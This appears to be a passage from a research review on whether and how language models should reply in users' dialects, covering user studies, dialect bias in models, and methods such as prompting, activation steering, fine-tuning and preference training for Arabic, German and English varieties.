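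This is weaker evidence against matching than it seems, because the chatbot was not matching the user. The researchers converted only the chatbot's lines and left the user's in Standard English. Raters may have reacted to the oddness of a doctor answering a Standard English question in African American English. They were also watching someone else's conversation. Much of the dialect in the strongest versions consisted of respelled pronunciations, more than three per turn, which can look like mockery.

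The result changed when the researchers turned the dialogues into audio. Eight raters preferred an African American voice to a standard American one. They rated that voice best with Standard English wording, but even with a little dialect in the wording, it scored higher than the standard voice on warmth and similarity to the rater. A voice can signal closeness without unusual spelling, so findings about written chat may not apply to spoken assistants, or vice versa.

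Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans what they would want in seven situations. The options were always Standard English, always African American English, automatic detection of the user's variety, a user-controlled switch, or no preference. Most answers favored Standard English or the switch. Standard English was especially popular for email, and automatic detection was more acceptable in text messages. Since variety matching is a form of automatic detection, these answers support it mainly in casual writing.

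The participants' caution does not seem to come from a belief that models cannot write the dialect. In the study's second part, 228 Black Americans rated texts without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models had seen a few authentic examples first. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4o-mini's continuations of interviews scored 1.18 for dialect features, while the speakers' own words scored 0.18. On average, raters did not find these continuations mocking. They were less sure about Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the original tweets. A model can therefore be convincing on average and still use more dialect than real speakers do.

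None of these studies asked people to write to a chatbot in their own dialect, read the same answer in both varieties and say which they preferred, so the only direct evidence that standard-only replies alienate users is a few comments and a small set of interviews. The evidence that bad dialect puts people off is stronger.

### Do users shift toward the model?

Users might adapt to a model without feeling alienated at all. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how people and ChatGPT adapt to each other in real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The measure compares how often B's replies contain a feature after A has used it with how often they contain it overall:

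convergence of B toward A = P(B uses it | A used it) − P(B uses it)

If 50% of a model's replies contain a negation, and the figure rises to 70% when the user's message contains one, the model's convergence on negation is 0.20. A score of zero means no adaptation, and a negative score means moving away. These are the averages for English, with conversations between people for comparison:

| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Nouns |
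|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to other people | 0.020–0.036 | 0.103–0.132 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, and ChatGPT adapted to users far more. ChatGPT also adapted more than its users did in the other seven languages Blevins examined, none of which was Arabic, German or Tamil. Adaptation did not consistently grow or shrink over a conversation, though steady adaptation at every turn can still add up. Blevins notes that Chen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o users became more similar to the model over time in their use of personal pronouns, but not in other features.

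A model can adapt this much to a user's topic and vocabulary and still answer dialect in the standard, because Blevins counted common nouns and small words such as pronouns and prepositions, not dialect features. A reply that picks up the user's word "budget" counts as convergence even if all its grammar is standard.

If people treat chatbots like other conversation partners, an Egyptian who keeps getting MSA replies may gradually write more MSA. Blevins's results make this plausible but do not demonstrate it. Chat logs alone could be misleading, because people who write less dialect also tend to get less of it back. A convincing test would randomly assign users to get replies in MSA or Egyptian and track how much dialect they write.

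Sandoval and colleagues cite research by Cunningham and others (2024) in which speakers of African American English often had to deliberately adapt their speech to language technology, which left them frustrated and alienated. They did so because the software failed to understand them, not because it replied in the standard. This fits the German survey, where understanding dialect was also the more popular request.

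Arabic speakers don't always match the script of the message they are answering. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) asked them which script they would use to answer a message in Arabizi and one in Arabic script. Algerians and Lebanese tended to match the other person. Egyptians leaned toward Arabic script in both cases, and Tunisians and Moroccans were more likely than the others to use Arabizi in both. The answers suggest that copying the user's habits would seem more natural in some countries than in others, though choosing a script is not the same as choosing a dialect.

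### Judging people by their dialect

A model can also treat dialect speakers unfairly regardless of how it replies to them. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave ten models texts with the same content in Standard German and in one of seven dialects. All ten models associated the dialect writers with negative traits and made decisions that reflected this. For example, Llama 3.1 70B consistently assigned dialect writers the jobs that require less education. The bias was stronger when the prompt simply stated that a person writes in dialect.

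SocietyByte's *Dialect Bias in AI* reports a similar pattern for Bernese German. Commercial assistants chose negative traits such as "stubborn" or "stupid" about 34% to 42% of the time for sentences in Bernese and 22% to 33% for the same sentences in Standard German. The models picked traits from a fixed list, so the study does not show that Bernese users get worse answers in ordinary chats. But a company that uses such a model to screen applicants could disadvantage dialect speakers, and teaching the model to reply in fluent Bernese would not necessarily change that.

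### When to match, use the standard or ask

The standard variety has advantages in a diglossic community. *From Multiple-Choice to Extractive QA* describes Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) as the shared language of culture, media and education in the Arab world. A Moroccan can forward an explanation in MSA to a colleague in Oman, who might struggle with the same text in Moroccan Arabic. An answer about a court summons may also sound more reliable in the standard variety.

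Replying in MSA also avoids having to guess the user's region. Eida and colleagues found a preference for Cairene, so a user from southern Egypt might get a reply in that dialect and find it more alienating than MSA.

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if a model treats the conversation and the text it produces separately. If an Egyptian asks in dialect for a letter to a landlord, the model can write the letter in MSA and discuss it in Egyptian. With that distinction, the evidence suggests these defaults:

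| Situation | Default |
|---|---|
| Casual or personal chat in dialect | Match the user, if the model writes the dialect well |
| A text for school, work or an authority | Write the text in the standard and discuss it in the user's variety |
| A question in dialect about law, money or health | Ask which variety the user prefers, or explain in dialect and keep the official terms in the standard |
| A message in the standard | Use the standard |
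| A dialect that the model writes badly | Use simple standard language |
| Signs that the user has trouble with the standard | Use dialect, even for serious subjects |

The studies support these defaults only indirectly. The condition in the first row matters a great deal. If a model writes good Egyptian Arabic but poor Bavarian, it should answer an Egyptian user in Egyptian Arabic and a Bavarian user in Standard German, even though both wrote in dialect. The last row is based on reasoning alone, because the surveys left out the people it concerns.

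Kou and colleagues argue that speakers should decide whether a model replies in their variety. Speakers of the same dialect disagree, however, so a vote would impose the majority's taste on everyone else. An individual setting would avoid this, and it is close to the switch that many of Sandoval and colleagues' participants chose. A model could offer the choice the first time someone writes in dialect and remember the answer. It should make the offer in both dialect and the standard, because the people who most need a reply in dialect might not understand a question asked only in MSA.

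## Prompts, steering and supervised fine-tuning

When a user chooses Egyptian Arabic in a settings menu, the model still has to be able to write it. Developers can work toward that without preference data by putting an instruction or examples in the prompt, changing the model's internal activations while it writes, fine-tuning it on example answers, or continuing its pretraining on billions of words of dialect. The effort ranges from writing one sentence to using tens of thousands of hours of computing time on specialized chips. The methods that take the least effort can also test what the model is already able to do. A one-sentence instruction contains almost no Egyptian vocabulary or grammar, so any Egyptian it brings out must already have been in the model.

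### Instructions and examples

Few methods achieve as much with as little effort as an explicit instruction. When Elozeiri and colleagues told ALLaM-7B to reply in dialect, its ADI2 score more than doubled in all four dialects they tested. Quality did not seem to suffer. Their Gemini judge's average grade for authenticity, coherence and fluency rose from 3.36 to 4.47 for ALLaM's Moroccan replies. Only Fanar's Saudi replies averaged slightly lower with the instruction (3.40 against 3.46). But higher authenticity accounts for part of these gains, and the same judge had missed a loss of fluency that people noticed, so a small loss of quality remains possible.

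An instruction that names the dialect requires someone to know which one the user speaks. A general instruction to copy the user's style avoids this, but when Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to do so, speakers of several English varieties found the replies less formal and more stereotyping. A dialect identification system could instead add the dialect of each message to the prompt. Confusing Syrian with Jordanian would do little harm, but mistaking a short MSA message for dialect would be worse, because the user would get a variety they had not used.

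Examples can take the place of an instruction. In five-example prompting, the developer puts five requests with dialect answers before the real request. The model predicts what comes next, so five dialect answers make a sixth more likely. Robinson and colleagues got more dialect out of Command-R+ this way. The drawback is that the examples make the prompt longer, and the model has to process them again with every new chat. *Jais 3* reports that cl100k, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4, splits an average Arabic word into 4.17 tokens, compared with 1.86 for Jais 3's own tokenizer. Five examples with 300 words in total would therefore take up about 1,250 tokens with cl100k and 560 with Jais 3's tokenizer.

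The earlier turns of a chat may work in the same way. Each MSA reply left in the conversation is another example of answering in MSA, which may be why GPT-4o returned to MSA so soon after the researcher asked for Egyptian.

### Steering with a vector or with neurons

Developers who have a model's weights can also steer it, which means changing its hidden states while it writes. Elozeiri and colleagues computed a steering vector for each dialect:

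1. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning from the MADAR collection, one in MSA and one in dialect. For Cairo and Rabat they had 12,000 pairs each.
2. They put each sentence into the chat template as if the model had written it, and recorded the average hidden state at one layer.
3. They subtracted the MSA average from the dialect average for each pair, then averaged the differences over all pairs.
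4. While the model wrote a reply, they added this vector to its hidden state at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α.

In symbols, with h for the hidden state and v for the vector:

v = average of [h(dialect sentence) − h(MSA sentence)]

h_new = h + α × v

The two sentences in a pair mean the same thing, so most of the content cancels out, leaving mainly the difference between the varieties. The vector's direction hardly changed once the researchers used at least 4,000 pairs.

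Their second method acts on single neurons, the units inside a layer that are active for some words and inactive for others. The researchers measured how often each neuron was active in MSA and in six city dialects. They then looked for neurons that were often active in at least one variety but very unevenly across varieties. Entropy measures the unevenness. To calculate it, they rescaled a neuron's activity rates so that they added up to 1, and used

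entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of words in Egyptian, 3% in Moroccan and 3% in MSA. The rescaled rates are 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, which gives an entropy of about 0.57. A neuron equally active in all three would have an entropy of 1.10. The researchers kept neurons in the lowest 1% for entropy that were also in the top 5% for activity in at least one variety. While the models generated text, they multiplied the activity of the target dialect's neurons by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar. Turning down the MSA neurons as well did not consistently improve results.

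The table compares both methods with the explicit instruction. The users' requests were in dialect throughout.

| Model and dialect | ADI2, instruction | ADI2, neurons | ADI2, vector | Judge, instruction | Judge, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 0.631 | 0.468 | 0.512 | 4.68 | 4.71 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 0.518 | 0.308 | 0.310 | 4.47 | 4.39 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 0.194 | 0.027 | 0.124 | 4.30 | 4.15 |
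| ALLaM, Syrian | 0.260 | 0.062 | 0.156 | 4.53 | 4.47 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 0.383 | 0.119 | 0.384 | 3.99 | 4.45 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 0.345 | 0.070 | 0.410 | 3.60 | 4.06 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 3.40 | 3.54 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 0.158 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 3.51 | 3.65 |

On ADI2, the instruction did better than the vector in six of the eight cases and nearly tied in a seventh. The judge preferred the vector for Fanar in every dialect, which Elozeiri and colleagues take as a sign that ADI2 does not capture quality. But no human raters compared the vector with the instruction, because they saw only replies written with the vector, with the neurons or with no intervention.

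The human ratings do measure the vector's effect on an uninstructed model. The average of fluency, coherence and authenticity rose for ALLaM in all four dialects, for example from 3.70 to 4.23 in Egyptian. For Fanar, it rose from 3.51 to 3.86 in Egyptian, hardly changed in Saudi and Syrian, and fell from 3.01 to 2.66 in Moroccan, where fluency and coherence declined.

Steering neurons was the weakest method. In ALLaM's Saudi and Syrian replies, it gave lower ADI2 scores than no intervention. The selected neurons make up less than 1% of the units in their layers and account for only 5% to 21% of the direction of the steering vector. Most of what distinguishes dialect from MSA in these models is therefore spread over many other units.

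ALLaM's scores stopped improving once the researchers had applied the vector to the first 10 to 20 tokens of a reply, and it wrote the rest in dialect without further steering. A simpler method may therefore be to start the reply with a dialect sentence and let the model continue, although three dialect words were not enough to keep GPT-4o in dialect in the AL-QASIDA chat. Fanar needed the vector for more tokens, but applying it to the whole reply made its Moroccan worse. The researchers therefore steered only the first 30 tokens in both models for the final comparison.

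They also tried steering with 300 requests in MSA. Steering the neurons had no effect, but the vector produced some dialect in ALLaM, with ADI2 scores of 0.293 for Moroccan and 0.215 for Egyptian. Fanar scored 0.102 and 0.059, and almost zero in the other dialects. This is valuable evidence about the models' inner workings because it shows that the vector can produce dialect even when the request gives no cue for it. It also shows a risk for variety matching, since a developer who left the Egyptian vector on for everyone would give dialect to people who write in MSA. Steering, like an instruction that names a dialect, therefore has to depend on who is asking.

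Steering adds almost no computing time per reply, but it requires open weights, parallel sentences, and a search for the right layer and strength. The researchers ran that search only for Egyptian and Moroccan and used one standard layer for the other dialects, which may be one reason the Saudi and Syrian results were weaker.

### A feature for informality

If a dialect needs its own vector, every new dialect needs its own parallel sentences. A general signal for casual language would be easier to reuse. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) found evidence of one in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an older Google model. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences containing words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "sick" in "before I'm sick" and "they look sick". Because the word is the same, the model can tell the two meanings apart only from context.

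They examined the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each hidden state down into a few active features from a list of 131,072. For each feature and language they calculated

Δ = P(active | slang use) − P(active | literal use)

A feature that is active in 40% of slang uses and 10% of literal uses scores 0.30. They compared the 100 highest-scoring features in each language. At the deeper of the two layers they studied, 10 features were on all three lists, and 210 were on only one. They then shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see how much overlap chance would produce. With shuffled labels, the lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than 7.

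Most of the model's signal for slang is therefore language-specific, but a small part is shared by all three languages. When Kialy and colleagues adjusted these shared features as the model generated text, the formality of its output changed in all three languages and in six others they had not used to find the features, including Japanese, Thai, Amharic and Georgian.

Steering a model toward informal Arabic might also make its output more dialectal, because casual Arabic is normally dialect. The neurons that Elozeiri and colleagues selected are consistent with this. The dialects shared many neurons with each other (an average pairwise overlap of 0.40 in ALLaM and 0.55 in Fanar, where 1 means identical sets) but few with MSA (0.09 and 0.14). The shared neurons could represent informality, or just grammar and vocabulary common to the dialects. A direct test would be to strengthen the informality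 features in Arabic and measure how dialectal the output becomes.

Even if that worked, it would not determine which dialect the model uses, and it could make replies too casual. An Egyptian who asks about a medical result may want a respectful answer in Egyptian Arabic, and a feature found through slang is poorly suited to producing one.

### Fine-tuning for Saudi Arabic

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the model needs no special prompt or intervention afterward. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, Barmandah (2025) fine-tuned the same version of ALLaM-7B using a dataset of 5,466 pairs of requests and answers, half in the Hijazi dialect of western Saudi Arabia and half in the Najdi dialect of the central region. Barmandah generated the pairs with a language model, curated them, and used 80% for training and the rest for development and testing.

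The method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), reduces how many numbers are trained by freezing the model's weights and training small additions to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers. At the setting Barmandah used, LoRA would instead train two thin matrices with 262,144 numbers in total, about 1.6% as many.

Barmandah trained two versions, one with a tag naming the dialect before each request and one without. A classifier then sorted the replies into MSA and four regional dialects, with "Gulf" counted as Saudi. Three native speakers also rated how correct the dialect was, on a scale up to 100%.

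| Model | Classified as Gulf | Average MSA probability | Speakers' dialect rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM before this fine-tuning | 47.97% | 32.63% | not rated |
| Fine-tuned, no tag | 80.50% | 9.26% | 66.92% |
| Fine-tuned, with tag | 84.21% | 6.21% | 68.83% |
| AceGPT-v2-8B | 67.94% | 22.02% | 28.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.55% | 11.10% | 28.17% |

Barmandah calls the second column of figures "MSA leak". It is the average probability that the classifier gave to MSA, not the share of replies in MSA.

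A few thousand examples clearly changed the model's output, but it is less certain how much its Saudi Arabic improved, because the classifier's results for the other models don't match the speakers' ratings. The classifier labeled about two thirds of the replies from AceGPT and Llama as Gulf Arabic, but Saudi speakers rated both models very low. Evidently a reply can be labeled Gulf Arabic and still sound wrong to a Saudi, so the original ALLaM's 47.97% may also be too high. In the study by Elozeiri and colleagues, which used different requests, human raters found that model's unsteered Saudi replies very formal, at 4.41 out of 5. The true improvement could therefore be larger than the classifier's results suggest, but the speakers did not rate the model before fine-tuning.

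The tag had little effect on the Gulf share, which rose by 32.5 points without it, or 90% of the gain with it. The classifier does not distinguish Hijazi from Najdi, so it could not test the tag's actual purpose and would give full marks to a model that answered every Hijazi request in Najdi.

A high score with the tag shows that the model follows a label. Ordinary users don't label their messages, so the untagged version is closer to real use, but its score doesn't show that the model matches the user's variety of Arabic either. Every test item called for a Saudi answer, so a model that wrote Saudi Arabic to everyone, including Egyptians and people writing in MSA, would have scored just as well. To measure matching, Barmandah would have had to give the model the same requests in MSA and check whether the answers changed.

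The training data has the same gap. If all the example answers are in Saudi dialect, the model can't learn from them when to use the dialect. Adding MSA requests with MSA answers would give it examples of when to use each variety and also help preserve its MSA.

Fine-tuning also made the replies more alike. Self-BLEU, which measures how much each reply overlaps with all the others on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.017 to 0.660 with the tag and to 0.600 without it. The model went through its training examples 15 times, which may have taught it a limited stock of phrases. However, the share of distinct word pairs rose from 0.76 to 0.89, which suggests more variety. Barmandah noticed some repetition, as well as MSA in replies to formal requests, which the training data covered poorly.

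### Building dialect text for Jais 3

Continual pretraining can supply a large vocabulary, which fine-tuning on a few thousand answers can't, because it trains the model further on predicting ordinary text at a much larger scale. For Jais 3, which appeared in November 2026, the developers trained five models on 201.5 billion tokens each and a sixth, the smallest, on slightly more because it splits text into more pieces. They took a quarter of the text from the original models' training data to limit forgetting, after finding that this share balanced learning Arabic and keeping older skills better than 10% or 50% did.

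*Jais 3* gives details of the two synthetic sources that supply most of the dialect text:

- **Parallel conversations.** GLM-5, a Chinese model, translated English conversations into a dialect, and Jais 2 wrote a second version. A language model scored both from 1 to 4 for dialect accuracy, meaning and naturalness, and software flagged unwanted switches into other languages. Each record keeps the English conversation beside the translation.
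- **Arabizi.** The developers started from 30 billion tokens of English web text and made Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan versions. After filtering, 25.1 billion tokens remained.

The parallel conversations make up 13.4% of Jais 3's training text. That includes about 6 percentage points of English originals and 3.5 of Arabizi, which leaves roughly 4 for dialect in Arabic script. Arabizi from all sources makes up about 16% of the training text, nearly as much as the natural Arabic web text and literature. Jais 3 was thus trained on far more dialect in Latin letters than in Arabic script.

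The conversations should help a model learn to match the user's dialect if both sides are in Egyptian, because web text seldom pairs an Egyptian request with an Egyptian answer. But the quality of synthetic dialect is limited by the model that writes it. If GLM-5 favors Cairene Arabic, as the models that Eida and colleagues tested did, the conversations will contain little Sa'idi, the dialect of southern Egypt. Translation also carries over the topics and manners of English conversations.

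The last part of pretraining contained much less dialect text. The developers finished with 3.47 billion tokens of chat data, Arabic Wikipedia, synthetic questions and older training text, and none of the sources they list is specifically for dialect. A similar final phase improved Agaram's predictions least in colloquial Tamil.

All this takes a lot of computing time. The main stage took about 1,800 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the smallest model and 76,900 hours on the newer H200 chips for the largest.

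The small Jais 3 models had the largest leads over their rivals. On FLORES+, a test of translation between English, MSA and eight dialects, Jais-3-0.9B scored 82.3 out of 100 with a language model as judge, while the next best model of its size scored 63.8. Jais-3-7B scored 90.6, against 79.4 for the similar-sized Jais 2. Among larger models, Google's gemma-4-31B-it scored 92.8, slightly more than Jais-3-32B (91.5) and the largest Jais 3 model (91.9), although the largest Jais 3 model was well ahead of the other open models in its size class. A general model can thus translate between Arabic varieties about as well as one with this extra training, but the combined score doesn't show how well either writes dialect.

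### Dialect in the post-training of Jais 3

The supervised fine-tuning data for Jais 3 contains a good deal of dialect, but it does not teach matching consistently. For the 1.37 million examples about Arab countries, the developers generated questions and answers by country and variety, then used a model to check that each answer was natural Arabic in the requested register. These examples include both dialect and MSA, a contrast that the Saudi dataset lacks.

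Another set teaches the model to follow precise instructions, such as using an exact number of question marks. Some of its 43,443 requests are in Gulf, Egyptian or Levantine Arabic. Software checks whether the answer obeys the instruction, and a language model checks whether it addresses the request. Neither check, as described, covers which variety of Arabic the answer uses, so an MSA answer to an Egyptian request could pass. A third, very small set is meant to make the model robust to misspellings and run-together words, and it treats dialect mixed into MSA as another kind of corrupted input. It trains the model to recover what the user meant but doesn't specify which variety to answer in.

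The preference stage probably changed little, because its training examples concern single tokens at the point where the model starts to repeat itself, and a penalty keeps the probabilities of other tokens close to their earlier values.

None of the rewards in the final reinforcement learning stage has a term for dialect, but one has a term for script. In the instruction-following tasks, an Arabic answer loses up to 0.2 points for Latin letters, and heavy use of the wrong script caps the reward at 0, compared with 1 for a perfect answer. This rule is meant to stop the model from slipping into English. If it also applies to Arabizi, it could discourage the model from using a skill it learned from billions of tokens.

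The developers measured some effects of this stage on the 3.7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on exam questions in five dialects rose by less than one point. Scores for converting between Arabic script and Arabizi rose by 3 to 6 points in Moroccan. In Egyptian, they rose by 3.5 points without extended reasoning and fell by 2.7 points with it. This stage therefore did no general damage to the model's dialect skills. It seems to matter less than earlier training, as in the English models that Kou and colleagues traced.

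The dialect tests in *Jais 3* cover identifying dialects, answering exam questions, translating and converting between scripts. None of them checks which variety the model uses when someone simply writes to it in dialect, but outside researchers can test this on the published checkpoints from every training stage.

### Lost or only unused?

The light methods give the clearest evidence that some dialect ability survives post-training, since a short instruction was enough to make both ALLaM and Fanar produce much more Egyptian and Moroccan. A steering vector is slightly weaker evidence, because the researchers compute it from thousands of dialect sentences. But it is a single list of numbers that they add repeatedly to the hidden state. It can't store a dialect's vocabulary, so the words it brings out must come from the model.

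Barmandah's fine-tuning is more ambiguous evidence of unused ability, because several thousand answers, repeated 15 times, can teach the model common Saudi words and phrases as well as a new default dialect. Continual pretraining is not evidence of unused ability, since its purpose is to add what the model lacks.

In some cases the ability does seem to be missing. Fanar's ADI2 score for Saudi stayed below 0.03 whether it was given an instruction or steered with neurons or a vector. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of its questions in Standard German when told to write in Bavarian. Such models need more dialect text, which a better prompt will not replace.

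A model that writes dialect when instructed may still have lost some of that ability in post-training. ALLaM, for example, may have written better Egyptian as a base model than it does now when told to. To find out, researchers would have to measure ability and default behavior separately at every stage. Instructions are unsuitable for this because base models often can't follow them, as happened with AL-QASIDA's English requests. Putting five examples in the prompt works for both base models and finished assistants.

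Suppose a base model has an ADI2 score of 0.40 on plain Egyptian requests and 0.50 when the prompt includes five examples. If the finished model scores 0.10 without examples but still 0.50 with them, training has changed the model's default but not its ability to write Egyptian, and a small amount of further training might restore the default. If the score with examples has also dropped, say to 0.20, the model has lost some of that ability, and the developer will probably have to retrain it on dialect text.

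## Preference data and rewards that teach matching

Preference tuning makes a model produce more of whatever its training judgments reward, so although it is suspected of removing dialect, it could in principle also restore it. Researchers have tried this with DPO, using pairs in which the preferred answer is in dialect, and with reinforcement learning, using a reward for dialect. Both methods can make a model write more dialect, but it is much harder to make the model do so only for the right users, in the right amount and without a loss of quality.

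### Pairs that always favor dialect

Kou and colleagues reran the preference stage of OLMo-2-1B, the smallest model in their trace. They started from the published SFT checkpoint and trained it on 120,000 of the original preference pairs plus new pairs, which they made in three steps:

1. They used rules to rewrite a request in African American English or Singlish.
2. The SFT model answered the Standard English version of the request.
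3. They rewrote this answer in the user's dialect and marked it as preferred. The unchanged answer became the rejected one.

The two answers in each pair had the same content, so the model could learn only about language variety from them. The pairs contained only some of each dialect's features, and the researchers measured the convergence ratio on the rest. A rise in that ratio would show that the model had learned to match users more generally, not just to repeat the forms in its training data. For comparison, they trained control models on extra pairs in which both answers were in Standard English.

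Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no measurable effect on the untrained features, although 20,000 pairs made up 14% of the data. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the ratio rose above the control in all four training runs, by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027, or 0.043 on average. The researchers preregistered the three smaller amounts and added the largest later.

The model did not learn when to use dialect, or how much. Its replies to people who wrote in Standard English contained 0.10 to 1.06 of the trained dialect features per 100 words, depending on the run, while the control models' replies contained none. Replies to Singlish users had 1.07 to 9.47 times as many of these features as the users' own messages, but replies in African American English had 0.17 to 0.47 times as many.

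The design of the pairs explains much of this. All the added requests are in dialect, so a general bonus for dialect satisfies every pair, and nothing discourages the model from using dialect with users who don't write in it. The pairs also never include an answer with too much dialect, so they set no upper limit on how much the model uses.

### Calibrated accommodation pairs

Kou and colleagues then designed what they call calibrated accommodation pairs, which add the missing comparisons. Each set starts with the model's own answer to the Standard English version of a request. Software then makes two dialect versions of that answer. In the matched version, it rewrites only enough sentences to approach the user's density of dialect features, and never exceeds 1.25 times that density. In the overdone version, it puts dialect features into every sentence.

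One of their requests comes from someone who can no longer afford theater tickets for a sister. The African American English version ends "Do y'all have any tips on how to handle this situation?" These three short answers are invented to show the principle:

- **Standard:** "Tell your sister the budget has run out. She isn't going to be angry. You don't need any expensive tickets."
- **Matched:** "Tell your sister the budget has run out. She ain't going to be angry. You don't need any expensive tickets."
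- **Overdone:** "Tell your sister the budget done run out. She ain't gon be angry. Y'all don't need no expensive tickets."

They yield three kinds of training pair:

| Pair type | The user writes in | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What it penalizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | African American English | Matched | Standard | Too little dialect |
| O | African American English | Matched | Overdone | Too much dialect |
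| A | Standard English | Standard | Overdone | Dialect the user never used |

The researchers again added 60,000 pairs, with 30,000 of type U and 15,000 each of types O and A. A general bonus for dialect now helps with the U pairs but hurts with the A pairs, so the model can satisfy both only by taking the user's variety into account.

On OLMo-2-1B, the calibrated pairs raised convergence on untrained features by 0.173 over the control, with no detectable increase in dialect for Standard English users. This gain was four times that of the one-sided pairs, but the comparison overstates the advantage because the researchers had fixed a formatting problem in the software in the meantime. One-sided pairs rebuilt with the newer software gained 0.201, so the calibrated pairs do not produce more matching. Their advantage is that the model overuses the trained features less. In Singlish replies,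 the density of these features was 0.79 times the user's with the calibrated pairs, compared with 10.41 times with the rebuilt one-sided pairs.

The researchers also removed or changed one component at a time. All figures are differences from the control, and the last two columns count dialect features per 100 words:

| Training data | Gain in convergence | Dialect for Standard English users | Dialect after a request for Standard English |
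|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated pairs | 0.173 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Without O pairs | 0.583 | 0.04 | 7.36 |
| Without A pairs | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| One-sided pairs, rebuilt | 0.201 | 0.38 | 2.42 |
| Matched target raised to 1.5 times the user's density | 0.340 | −0.01 | 1.61 |
| SFT on the matched answers instead | −0.001 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Without the O pairs, convergence more than tripled, but the model kept writing dialect even when users asked it not to. More surprisingly, the gain almost vanished without the A pairs, even though they contain no dialect users. This may be because the U pairs make dialect more likely and the O pairs make it less likely, so they largely cancel out unless the A pairs tie the choice to the user's variety. Each of these variants had only one or two training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

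In the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the matched answers and then ran DPO on pairs with only Standard English answers. Convergence did not change, and the model's instruction-following score fell by 5.9 points. SFT may have taught the model nothing about matching, or DPO may have erased what it had learned. Measuring convergence between the two stages would have shown which, and this matters to any developer who adds dialect to the SFT data but leaves the preference data unchanged.

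### Where the calibrated pairs fell short

Kou and colleagues had set five criteria before seeing any results. The calibrated pairs met two of them: convergence rose by at least 0.02, and the ability to follow instructions did not suffer. They failed the other three:

- **Amount of dialect.** Replies were supposed to come closer to the user's density than with the original one-sided pairs. In African American English they reached only 0.17 times the user's density, against 0.18 for the one-sided pairs. Singlish was much closer (0.79 against 2.59), but the one-sided runs varied too widely for a clear difference.
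- **Response to changes in the amount.** When the researchers made a Singlish request more dialectal, the reply's density rose by only 0.19 times as much. The one-sided model's rose by 3.61 times as much. The criterion asked for the steeper slope, so the calibrated pairs failed it, although 0.19 is closer than 3.61 to the ideal of 1.
- **Requests for Standard English.** Users who wrote in dialect but asked for an answer in Standard English still got some dialect.

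The training pairs partly caused the first failure. Only 39% of the supposedly matched answers came within 25% of the user's dialect density, because many answers had too few sentences to rewrite. The model therefore learned from examples that mostly had too little dialect. The third failure would matter most to users who want to choose the variety themselves. None of the three pair types teaches the model what to do when a user's instruction conflicts with the variety they write in.

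The method also did poorly on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where it raised convergence by only 0.017, just short of the required 0.02, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154. In a blind check of 20 replies from each version, the expert panel found none exaggerated. This model was trained with LoRA instead of updating all its weights, so its size may not explain the weak result. The strong result for calibrated pairs therefore rests on one model with a billion parameters, trained and tested on English that software had converted into dialect.

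### A reward for dialect features

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, compared DPO with reinforcement learning for Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They used versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained them in three stages:

1. **Continual pretraining** on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing in 18 varieties of English, taken from the International Corpus of English.
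2. **SFT**, either on ordinary answers or on answers that software had converted into one of the three varieties.
3. **Alignment** by one of three methods: DPO, GRPO or GSPO.

For DPO, each pair consists of a converted answer and its Standard English original. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to each request (four here). Training makes answers with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) works the same way but adjusts for the probability of the whole answer instead of each token.

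GRPO and GSPO used the same reward:

R = 0.8 × D + 0.1 × C + 0.1 × S

C and S measure how close the answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. D measures dialect. A classifier estimates the probability *p* that each feature on a list occurs in the answer, and

D = log(1 + p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

The list has 20 features for Australian, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian English. They come from eWAVE, a database in which linguists record the grammatical features of English around the world. Painter and colleagues put D, C and S on a common scale before adding them.

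These weights allow a large loss of meaning. An answer one standard deviation above average in dialect and three below average on both meaning scores still gets 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2, while an average answer gets 0.

### More reward, but no more dialect

GRPO achieved the highest dialect reward in all three model families. Painter and colleagues then counted dialect markers with separate software, which looks for specific words, spellings and constructions. The table shows the averages for the models trained on a single variety:

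| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Dialect reward (D) | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama | Markers per 1,000 tokens | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Qwen | Dialect reward (D) | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| Qwen | Markers per 1,000 tokens | 2.34 | 2.32 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Gemma | Dialect reward (D) | 1.57 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.62 |
| Gemma | Markers per 1,000 tokens | 2.36 | 1.79 | 1.69 | 1.44 |

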